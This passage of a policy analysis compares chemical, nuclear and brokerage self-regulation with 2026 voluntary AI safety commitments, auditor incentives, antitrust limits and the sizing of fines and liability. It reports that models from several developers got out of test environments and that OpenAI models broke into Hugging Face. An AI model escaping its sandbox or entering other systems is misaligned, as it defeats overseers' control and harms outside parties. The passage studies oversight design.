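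Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, but less once the programme existed. If so, the programme reduced the harm a careless firm did to its rivals without making members' plants cleaner. It may also have given those rivals less reason to complain about the firm. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see them rather than how they behave.

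### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, although no law requires membership. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said the institute aims to improve performance beyond what laws or regulations require. INPO has a staff of 300 and borrows about 60 more people from the industry.

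INPO's inspections are much more thorough than anything in Responsible Care. When the United States had 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, INPO's teams spent five or six weeks at every site every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO also collects the same performance data from every plant throughout the year, so managers can compare their utility with the rest of the industry.

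INPO grades each plant from 1 to 4 and does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of other utilities find out whose plants are doing poorly. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a mandatory meeting for chief executives about the evaluations, where those with poor plants have to explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. The chairman of American Electric Power, a large utility, said that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant and knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

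Peer pressure is more credible when the peers would share the cost of a failure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who wants more nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact and says it led to INPO's creation. He also claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Camacho reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Leaving INPO could therefore cost a utility a great deal, so INPO can threaten a much larger penalty than most voluntary bodies can.

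INPO can also turn to the government. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The NRC also routinely relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that NRC rules require, and checks every year that the accreditation process meets those rules. Independent five-member panels, with three members from outside the utilities, decide whether to renew each accreditation.

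### What the nuclear record can prove

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal. The country has had no similar accident since Three Mile Island.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose roughly 100 reactors ran for 45 years. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of no accident would be 41 per cent. At a quarter of that risk, it would be 80 per cent. A clean record would not be surprising in either case. There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, and that years of inspections had missed the damage.

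Running time clearly rose, but the cause is uncertain. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO, but also the utilities' own culture, the NRC and its newer approach to risk. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Chemical companies' emissions also fell sharply after Responsible Care began, and only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme was probably not the cause.

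Safety may also have paid for itself. The INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns. If much of what INPO recommends saves utilities money once they know how to do it, INPO has mainly filled a gap in their knowledge. Its record is then weaker evidence about whether a voluntary body can make firms do things that cost them money.

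Nuclear utilities also had less reason than most companies to cut corners because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation limited competition between them. When the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, the Oil & Gas Journal objected that oil companies are more numerous, use more varied technology, have more trade secrets to protect and run a greater risk of breaking competition law if they act together. AI developers are few, but they have the same worries about trade secrets and competition law.

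INPO faces a new test because dozens of new companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Most have yet to run a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that established utilities credit to INPO. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, citing the industry's own safety culture. If INPO works partly because public regulation is strong, fewer inspections may weaken the self-regulation that the NRC is relying on.

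### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Until 1983 a broker could avoid joining FINRA's predecessor by accepting direct supervision from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator. Congress then made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public.

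A broker now usually has to leave the business if it leaves FINRA, so members can't escape a penalty by resigning, as a chemical company could have done. For the same reason, FINRA doesn't need a shared disaster to keep its members.

FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was about 6 per cent of Robinhood's revenue for 2020. FINRA also publishes the disciplinary records of firms and individual brokers, so customers can check them before opening an account.

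The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can reduce or cancel its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In a short online proposal for a similar body for AI developers, Mark calls this arrangement supervised self-regulation.

These powers did not stop Bernard Madoff from running one of the largest frauds in history. His firm was a member for decades, but neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered the fraud before he confessed in 2008. Much of it took place in the firm's investment advice business, over which FINRA had little authority. An AI body that inspected only released models would similarly miss problems in models that developers use only internally.

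It is hard to say how much misconduct FINRA prevents. Nearly every broker has to belong, so researchers lack a comparison group, as they do with INPO.

### A checklist

The three cases differ in six ways that could affect whether self-regulation works.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | About 180 members, and many firms outside | 26 utilities | More than 3,000 firms |
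| Shared fate | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Weaker |
| Visible compliance | Self-assessment, later certified procedures | Long inspections, with grades that only the industry sees | Examinations and public disciplinary records |
| Real penalties | Almost none | Pressure from peers, insurers and the regulator | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Public authority behind the body | None that enforces the code | NRC | SEC |
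| Standard that counts third-party harm | In principle, but with no required results | Largely, because an accident would hurt every utility | Partly, through the SEC's duty to protect investors |

Strong evidence from several industries shows that firms share a fate, because one firm's failure can hurt its rivals. Barnett and King cite a study in which one drug company's recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 per cent on average. In the car industry, a recall by Ford or Chrysler hurt General Motors more than the company that issued it. But Responsible Care shows that a shared fate is not enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies knew they shared one, yet the programme's members cleaned up no faster than non-members.

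The case against relying on a code without inspection or penalties is also fairly strong. Two research teams using different methods found that such a code did not reduce pollution, though both studied the same programme in one country. The evidence that certifying procedures adds little comes from two studies of that programme, which shared two researchers.

Real penalties and a public authority probably matter, but this conclusion rests mainly on comparing Responsible Care with INPO. King and Lenox suggest that INPO succeeded because of the NRC's power to punish, but they also list its smaller membership and weaker competition. Two cases, one a success and the other a disappointment, are too few to separate these explanations. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial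 checks on compliance and a forum for negotiating new rules. The table leaves out the forum, which could matter a good deal for a technology that changes every few months.

When an industry has few firms, they can more easily watch one another and notice who is falling behind. FINRA is only one case, but it suggests that a large industry can regulate itself without this advantage if the law requires every firm to join the self-regulatory body and provides for oversight of how that body uses its powers.

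The economic argument supports counting third-party harm more strongly than the record of self-regulation does. The difference between accidents and pollution under Responsible Care fits that argument, but it is a single comparison from one industry.

Safety standards can end up weak when an industry's own lobby group writes them. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. According to the campaign group Oil Change International, the Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily meet. The government had based its own safety rules on them, so the required minimum was too low as well.

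## Judging the AI industry's own safety arrangements

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers signed two sets of voluntary commitments and began planning a standards body. No law requires companies to take part. The arrangements could still make doing the minimum less attractive if companies that break their promises lose customers or staff, or are sued.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four things:

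1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

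Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the Accord's clause on hacking follows disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had got out of test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

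Officials and the six companies set dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. The auditors may help write those standards, which would give them a reason to find the standards adequate later.

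The Accord goes beyond California's law, which doesn't require an audit. But it prescribes only who should check the controls, not how much protection they should provide. One company could build defences against foreign intelligence services and another against amateurs, and both could call their controls "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

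According to AP, the companies had also made some of these promises before or were already keeping them. In 2023, seven companies promised in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to test their models before release, partly with independent experts. When Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on those promises two years later, the average was only a little over 50 per cent.

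Most of the dangers the Accord lists would hurt people outside the industry. But the reports go to a committee of directors, who normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Even a committee that is completely independent of the managers may consider only the harm a failure would do to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can take them to court for failing to do so.

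OpenAI already had one of the four layers, alarms, when its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but staff let the test go on after the first alarm. An internal team with the authority to keep the test shut down might have prevented the break-in. An auditor might have noticed in the spring that warnings weren't reaching the people who needed them, but only if the auditor checked how staff handled alarms as well as whether alarms existed. The board committee would probably have heard about the break-in afterwards.

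### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The idea dates from July, when Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation like FINRA, which regulates brokers, to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected most of the money to come from the industry, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

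Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what it could do to a member that failed to meet its standards.

The comparison with FINRA makes the planned body look stronger than it would be. A broker that leaves FINRA usually has to leave the business, and the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions. The three AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Under the plan, membership would be voluntary, no public agency would supervise the body, and a company could leave when a standard became expensive.

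The proposed safety body might still be useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), its main job would be to write practical benchmarks for the safety commitments that the three companies have already made. These commitments can be so vague that outsiders cannot tell what would count as breaking them, as AI Lab Watch found with OpenAI's "High" security standard. A benchmark would make the commitments comparable, even if it didn't strengthen them.

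The body's membership is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic got the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, so the body would start with the companies that seem to need it least. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Higher standards at three careful developers won't help much if a thief can steal an equally good model from a fourth that hasn't raised its standards.

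### The Paris Call

On 9 November six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists them all. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries signed that day. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

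ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone. This gives anyone who wants to compare companies more than the Accord does.

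For their part, the governments promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Of the three arrangements, the Paris Call comes closest to dealing with third-party harm, although clarifying who is responsible is only a first step towards making those responsible pay. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

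A looser text followed on 4 December, when King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from six large technology companies. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But the industry-backed guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), so they are closer to a statement of values than a standard.

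| | White House Accord | Planned standards body | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level above the required minimum? | Adds audits and oversight, but no level of protection | Would set standards, starting from existing promises | Adds disclosure and outside testing, but no level of protection |
| Can outsiders see compliance? | Only what a company chooses to publish | Undecided | Partly, through the public repository |
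| Loss for falling short | No stated penalty, possibly a lawsuit | Undecided | No stated penalty |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company | The body may certify auditors, and the industry would probably fund the body | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
| Who is outside? | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | Meta, xAI and smaller developers | Google, Meta, xAI, and the US and Chinese governments |
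| Third-party harm | Lists dangers to the public, but reports to directors | Depends on who writes the standards | Governments will clarify responsibility |

### When an auditor deters

An audit changes a company's behaviour only if it is thorough enough, and how thorough auditors are depends on how they earn their money. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually adopt whatever works best for others like them. In the model, the government wants to reward good audits but cannot tell them from bad ones.

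Bova and colleagues warn that an obvious solution, paying auditors for the violations they catch, can discourage good audits. Companies behave well when they expect a thorough audit, so a thorough auditor finds no violations to be paid for.

Paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find can reward superficial audits over thorough ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company saves 40 by violating a standard and loses 100 if the auditor catches it. A thorough auditor catches 80 per cent of violations and a superficial one 20 per cent, but the thorough audit costs 5 more to carry out. The expected penalty is 80 under the thorough auditor, so the company complies, but only 20 under the superficial one, so it violates the standard. With a bounty of 20, the thorough auditor loses 5 because there are no violations to find, while the superficial auditor makes 4 on average. If companies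 couldn't tell which kind of auditor they would get, thorough work would earn more than superficial work only while more than about 42 per cent of them were violating the standard.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, under which an auditor gets its reward unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have found. Suppose the reward is 20. The thorough auditor keeps 15 after its extra cost. The superficial auditor misses 80 per cent of violations. If half of those later come to light, it loses the reward 40 per cent of the time and keeps 12 on average. Being thorough pays better as long as more than about 31 per cent of missed violations come to light.

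Under the Accord, the company hires its own auditor, and the terms don't penalize the auditor for missing a problem. With the same numbers, a superficial auditor would keep all 20 and a thorough one only 15. The company could also replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. Concern for its reputation might keep an auditor honest, but only if people eventually learn what it missed. They would probably learn about a model that broke into another company, but they might never find out that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights.

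There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

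AI companies could copy parts of this scheme, for example by paying into a common fund and letting the standards body or a government agency assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations know enough to audit a leading developer, and AI auditors have no measurement as simple as a factory's chimney emissions. The Gujarat factories also faced a regulator that could punish them.

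Even a perfect auditor deters nobody if the findings have no consequences. In the example, the thorough auditor keeps the company honest only if the company would lose more than 50 by being caught. It may lose much less if the report goes only to its own board.

### When a promise holds

Companies sometimes keep promises that no court will enforce because they expect to deal with one another again. Kunreuther and Heal's prisoner's dilemma, in which protection costs each firm 240, shows when this works. In a single round, a firm saves 40 by skipping protection if the other firm buys it, but if neither buys it, both end up 40 worse off than if both had.

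Now suppose the firms face this choice every quarter, and each promises to protect itself for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks its promise saves 40 in the first quarter. Its rival then returns to the minimum, and the first firm is 40 worse off in every later quarter. The rival's threat to do so is credible because the minimum is its best choice once the agreement has collapsed.

If a firm gives each quarter's costs 90 per cent of the weight of the previous quarter's, the later losses from breaking its word add up to 360. That is more than the 40 it would save, so the firm keeps its word.

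This only works if the rival finds out, because a firm that can hide its breach keeps saving 40 a quarter until someone notices. At the same weight of 90 per cent, the promise holds as long as the rival would notice within six quarters. The weight a firm gives to the future also depends on the chance of another round. If that weight drops below 50 per cent, perhaps because one company is about to win the race permanently, the promise fails even if the rival notices after one quarter.

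The Accord meets these conditions only in part. The companies made their promises in public and will meet regularly. But a rival can hardly accuse a company of breaking a promise to have "robust" controls, and may not see the audit. The repository in the Paris Call and the benchmarks of the planned standards body would both make broken promises easier to spot, which may be worth more than any protection they add.

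However, promises between rivals can't solve the problem of third-party harm. If protection costs 300, both firms prefer the minimum, so neither can punish the other by going back to it. A firm that breaks its promise gains 100 if its rival protects itself and 120 if the rival doesn't. Customers, employees or a government agency would therefore have to impose a loss of more than 120 to be sure that the firm keeps its promise.

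### What the Accord would do to the race

The promises in the Accord cover controls but not speed. Gan applies the three-lab race model to the Accord to estimate what would happen if audits led every lab to do more safety research. If all of them raised safety's share of their computing power from 5 to 10 per cent, they would also increase their capabilities research from 50 to 59 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 68 per cent. With 25 per cent devoted to safety, the chance would still be 54 per cent, but adding a common limit on research would reduce it to 4 per cent.

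Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 per cent more productive and the labs did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In Gan's model, however, the labs speed up because going fast has become less dangerous, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases Gan tries, this speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

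These assumptions favor the Accord, since it doesn't require any company to spend more on safety research. But they also omit a way it could help. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure monitoring and oversight themselves, and an auditor who discovers that nobody is reading the alarms can reduce the risk without any new research. The calculation is best read as a reason not to expect the Accord to slow anyone down. It provides little evidence about whether the Accord would prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

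### What companies can do sooner than Congress

The strongest argument for these arrangements is speed. The Accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest bill before Congress, but even if Congress passes it, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months. Leading developers release several models in that time.

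The companies also have the expertise. ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry worry the federal government's testing centre lacks the technical skill and money to examine the most complex models. They have an interest in saying so, but they have a point about cost. Investigators needed about $400,000 of computing just to study the Hugging Face incident.

Voluntary rules are also easier to change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes companies' freedom to pick their own auditors, who don't need a government licence. A licensing system can exclude capable newcomers and lock in methods that soon go out of date. This freedom is an advantage, but it also lets a company pick an undemanding auditor.

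Defenders also argue that the promises can be enforced. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers, so it may be able to enforce the companies' public commitments. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent audit would be taking a serious risk. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in an FTC case over privacy promises it had broken.

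The Facebook case also shows the limits of this remedy. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek a penalty if the company violates it. Facebook paid its penalty for violating a 2012 order. The FTC would also have to find out about the breach and show that a claim was false. That is much easier to show for "we have hired an auditor" than for "our controls are robust".

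The Cato Institute, which mostly approves of the commitments, asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action and who would decide whether controls are robust. Its main worry is that the government could punish companies at will, because nobody has defined its powers. The threat of arbitrary punishment gives companies a reason to please the administration, which doesn't always mean being careful.

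If the FTC enforced the promises consistently, they would become part of the required minimum. Companies would then have the same reason as under SB 53 to promise less than they intend to do.

### Comfortable standards and delayed laws

Critics rightly object that auditors depend on their clients. Critics also expect companies to set standards they already meet. The evidence so far supports this, because the Accord repeats some existing practices and the planned body would begin with its founders' existing promises. The American Petroleum Institute wrote standards that almost every oil company could easily meet, and an AI body that needed every member's agreement would be under the same pressure to set easy standards.

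A standard that requires nothing new can still be useful if developers are in a coordination game, where each mainly needs to know that the others are doing what they claim. A modest standard with reliable inspection could provide that assurance, and members could raise the level later. But if a developer does best by doing the minimum whatever the others do, assurance won't help, and the standard will stay undemanding.

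The third objection is that voluntary promises delay binding law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the administration as endorsing a light approach just as calls for regulation were growing. In AP's report, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

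Companies can profit from such a delay even if they keep every promise. Suppose a law would cost them 100, would prevent 300 of harm to the public, and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. A voluntary code would cost them 20 and prevent 50 of harm, and the law would replace it if passed. If the code reduces the law's chance of passing to 20 per cent, the companies' expected cost falls from 50 to 36. The expected harm prevented also falls, from 150 to 100. With these numbers, the public gains from the code only if the law still has more than a 40 per cent chance of passing.

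It is hard to tell whether the Accord has had this effect. The Biden administration said in 2023 that it would pursue legislation alongside the voluntary commitments, and three years later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, though it might not have passed one anyway. Members of Congress have put forward tougher proposals since the Accord, so it hasn't ended the discussion. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a future law requires only the four layers, the companies will have set their own legal minimum.

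### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Victims can sue for three times their losses. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any benefits. They judge most joint standards more leniently under the "rule of reason", which weighs the effects on competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this rule to qualifying research ventures and to standards development.

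Companies therefore face fairly low antitrust risk if they publish a common method for testing AI models, or share incident reports that leave out prices and product plans. An agreement to release AI models more slowly is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Gan would treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption harmless.

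Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors could not justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

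Antitrust law also protects outsiders from the people who write the standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, fears similar conduct by the largest American AI companies and has accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

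Gomez has a commercial interest, but even standards written in good faith can favour large companies. A $5 million audit costs a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.01 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $100 million in revenue 5 per cent. Giving smaller developers seats on the standards body and basing requirements on how dangerous a model is would reduce the problem.

Antitrust law hinders an industry body most when the body tries to enforce its rules. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. If they jointly refused to do business with a developer that fell short, they would risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott. King and Lenox gave antitrust law as one reason Responsible Care never punished its members.

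A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, runs no antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. Companies that want to do something more ambitious together would be safer with the government involved. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. Courts have also held that securities law displaces antitrust law for some conduct that the SEC supervises, so the federal oversight that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted might have given their standards body some legal protection. Without that oversight, the body will probably have to avoid joint limits on speed and be careful about how it punishes anyone.

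## Choosing a remedy that fits the failure

A government can do things that antitrust law makes hard for rival companies to do together. It can fine developers, make them pay for the harm they cause, require them to buy insurance, set binding standards or share the cost of protection. Which of these makes sense depends on why developers do too little on security.

In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, each firm expects to lose 280 if both do only the minimum. The table shows what each firm would gain or lose if a law required both to protect themselves, and what it could gain by secretly breaking that law while the other complied.

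| Cost of protection | Effect of the law on each firm | Gain from evading it | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 95 better off | None (a loss of 15) | Assurance that the other firm complies |
| 240 | 40 better off | 40 | A penalty |
| 300 | 20 worse off | 100 | A larger penalty, from someone outside the industry |

When security costs 185, the firms are in a coordination game, and Kunreuther and Heal think regulation is worth considering because every firm gains from it. Each firm would pay up to 95 for inspections that convinced both to invest. At 240 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they might lobby for regulation and then try to evade it. At 300 they would lobby against it, and the only case for it is the harm to outsiders.

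Regulators will rarely know which of these situations they face. Inspection is a sensible first step, because it may be enough on its own at 185, and at 240 or 300 a penalty is useless without it.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose protection costs 240 and a firm that does only the minimum expects to pay a fine of F. If firm B protects itself, firm A pays 240 with protection and 200 + F without it, so A protects itself only if F is above 40. If B does only the minimum, A pays 340 with protection and 280 + F without it, so F must be above 60.

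A fine between 40 and 60 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which both firms may protect themselves but are not certain to. Above 60, protection is the best choice for each firm whatever the other does. Kunreuther and Heal's general formula is that protection is dominant when F exceeds c − p(L − X), where X is a firm's expected loss from its unprotected rivals. Here that threshold is 240 − 0.2 × (1000 − 100), or 60.

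The fine has to be larger when failures spread easily. In the network of ten firms, where one failure can hit everyone, it would have to exceed about 163 to persuade the first firm to protect itself. Once nine firms were protected, a fine just above 40 would be enough to persuade the last. A regulator could therefore start with a high fine and lower it later.

These are expected fines, so the actual fine must be larger if inspectors miss some violations. If they catch only one in fifty, an expected fine of 60 requires an actual fine of 3,000, three times what a failure costs the firm. For a developer that saves $10 million by skipping a measure and has a 2 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. The EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

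A fine can also be too large. Suppose again that each failure costs outsiders 500. A firm that does the minimum then imposes an expected cost of up to 200 on others, half on its rival and half on outsiders. An expected fine of 200 would persuade both firms to buy protection at 300. If protection cost one firm 500, that firm would rather pay the fine. This is the right choice, because its protection would prevent only 400 of harm, including harm to itself. An expected fine of 350 would make it buy the protection anyway. Basing the fine on the harm to others avoids this mistake, but the regulator has to estimate that harm.

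To keep firms from hiding their failures, the penalty for concealing an incident has to be larger than the penalty for one they report. If a firm pays 60 for an incident it reports, and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it says nothing, the penalty for concealment has to be above 300.

### Making firms pay for the harm they cause

An inspector can fine a firm for doing the minimum only after noticing that protection is missing. Liability applies after harm occurs, so nobody has to inspect the firm or estimate the harm in advance.

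Suppose each firm must compensate the other for failures that spread from its own systems. Kunreuther and Heal find that if B protects itself, A will too whenever protection costs less than 300, because without it A expects to lose 200 from its own failures and pay B 100. If B does the minimum, A still expects to lose 280 without protection. Protection at a cost of 240 is now A's better choice whatever B does. If the firms must also compensate outsiders, A's expected loss without protection rises by another 100, and protection is the better choice whatever B does even at a cost of 300.

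This works only if victims can prove who harmed them. If they succeed in 40 per cent of cases, A expects to pay others 80 instead of 200 when B is protected. Its total expected loss is then 280, so it will not spend 300 on protection. Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages by 2.5, but they seldom have a reliable estimate of how many victims never get to court.

Proving what caused a failure can be slow and expensive. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to find which bag had destroyed the plane over Lockerbie. They also cite a New York ruling that someone who carelessly sets fire to a building must compensate its owner, but not the owners of other buildings the fire reaches. If courts treated AI failures that way, a developer would have no legal reason to worry about harm that spreads beyond the first victim.

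### When strict liability fails

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Varian shows that the better rule can depend on how the firms' efforts combine.

When total effort determines the risk, the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply should bear everyone's losses. In the example of the five identical developers who each lose 10 from a failure, if one has to bear all 50, it will supply 3.91 units of effort, the best total for the group. The other four will do nothing, which is harmless because only total effort matters.

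The same rule makes failure certain in the weakest-link case, where the least careful firm determines the risk. If one firm has to compensate the other four, those four lose nothing from a failure and make no effort, so the first firm can't reduce the risk however hard it works.

A negligence rule avoids this. In the earlier example where outsiders lose 450, the best level of effort is 4.61 for every firm. Suppose a court requires that level of care. If the other four firms meet it, a firm that also meets it has a total cost of 4.71. If that firm reduced its effort to 2.30, as it would without liability, it would have to pay for everyone else's losses, and its expected cost would be about 52. Everyone meeting the standard is therefore an equilibrium. Varian adds that it is not the only one, but with a legal standard all the firms at least know which level to aim for.

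A court has to know what level of care to require, and judges are not experts in protecting model weights. Trout points out that courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry. Developers could then limit their liability by keeping the industry's standards low.

### Companies that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell, whose work Trout draws on, has studied how this weakens liability.

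Suppose a start-up has $5 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. It would prevent $160 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But the start-up cannot lose more than $5 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $40 million a year. A company with $50 billion in assets would save the full $160 million, so it would take the precaution.

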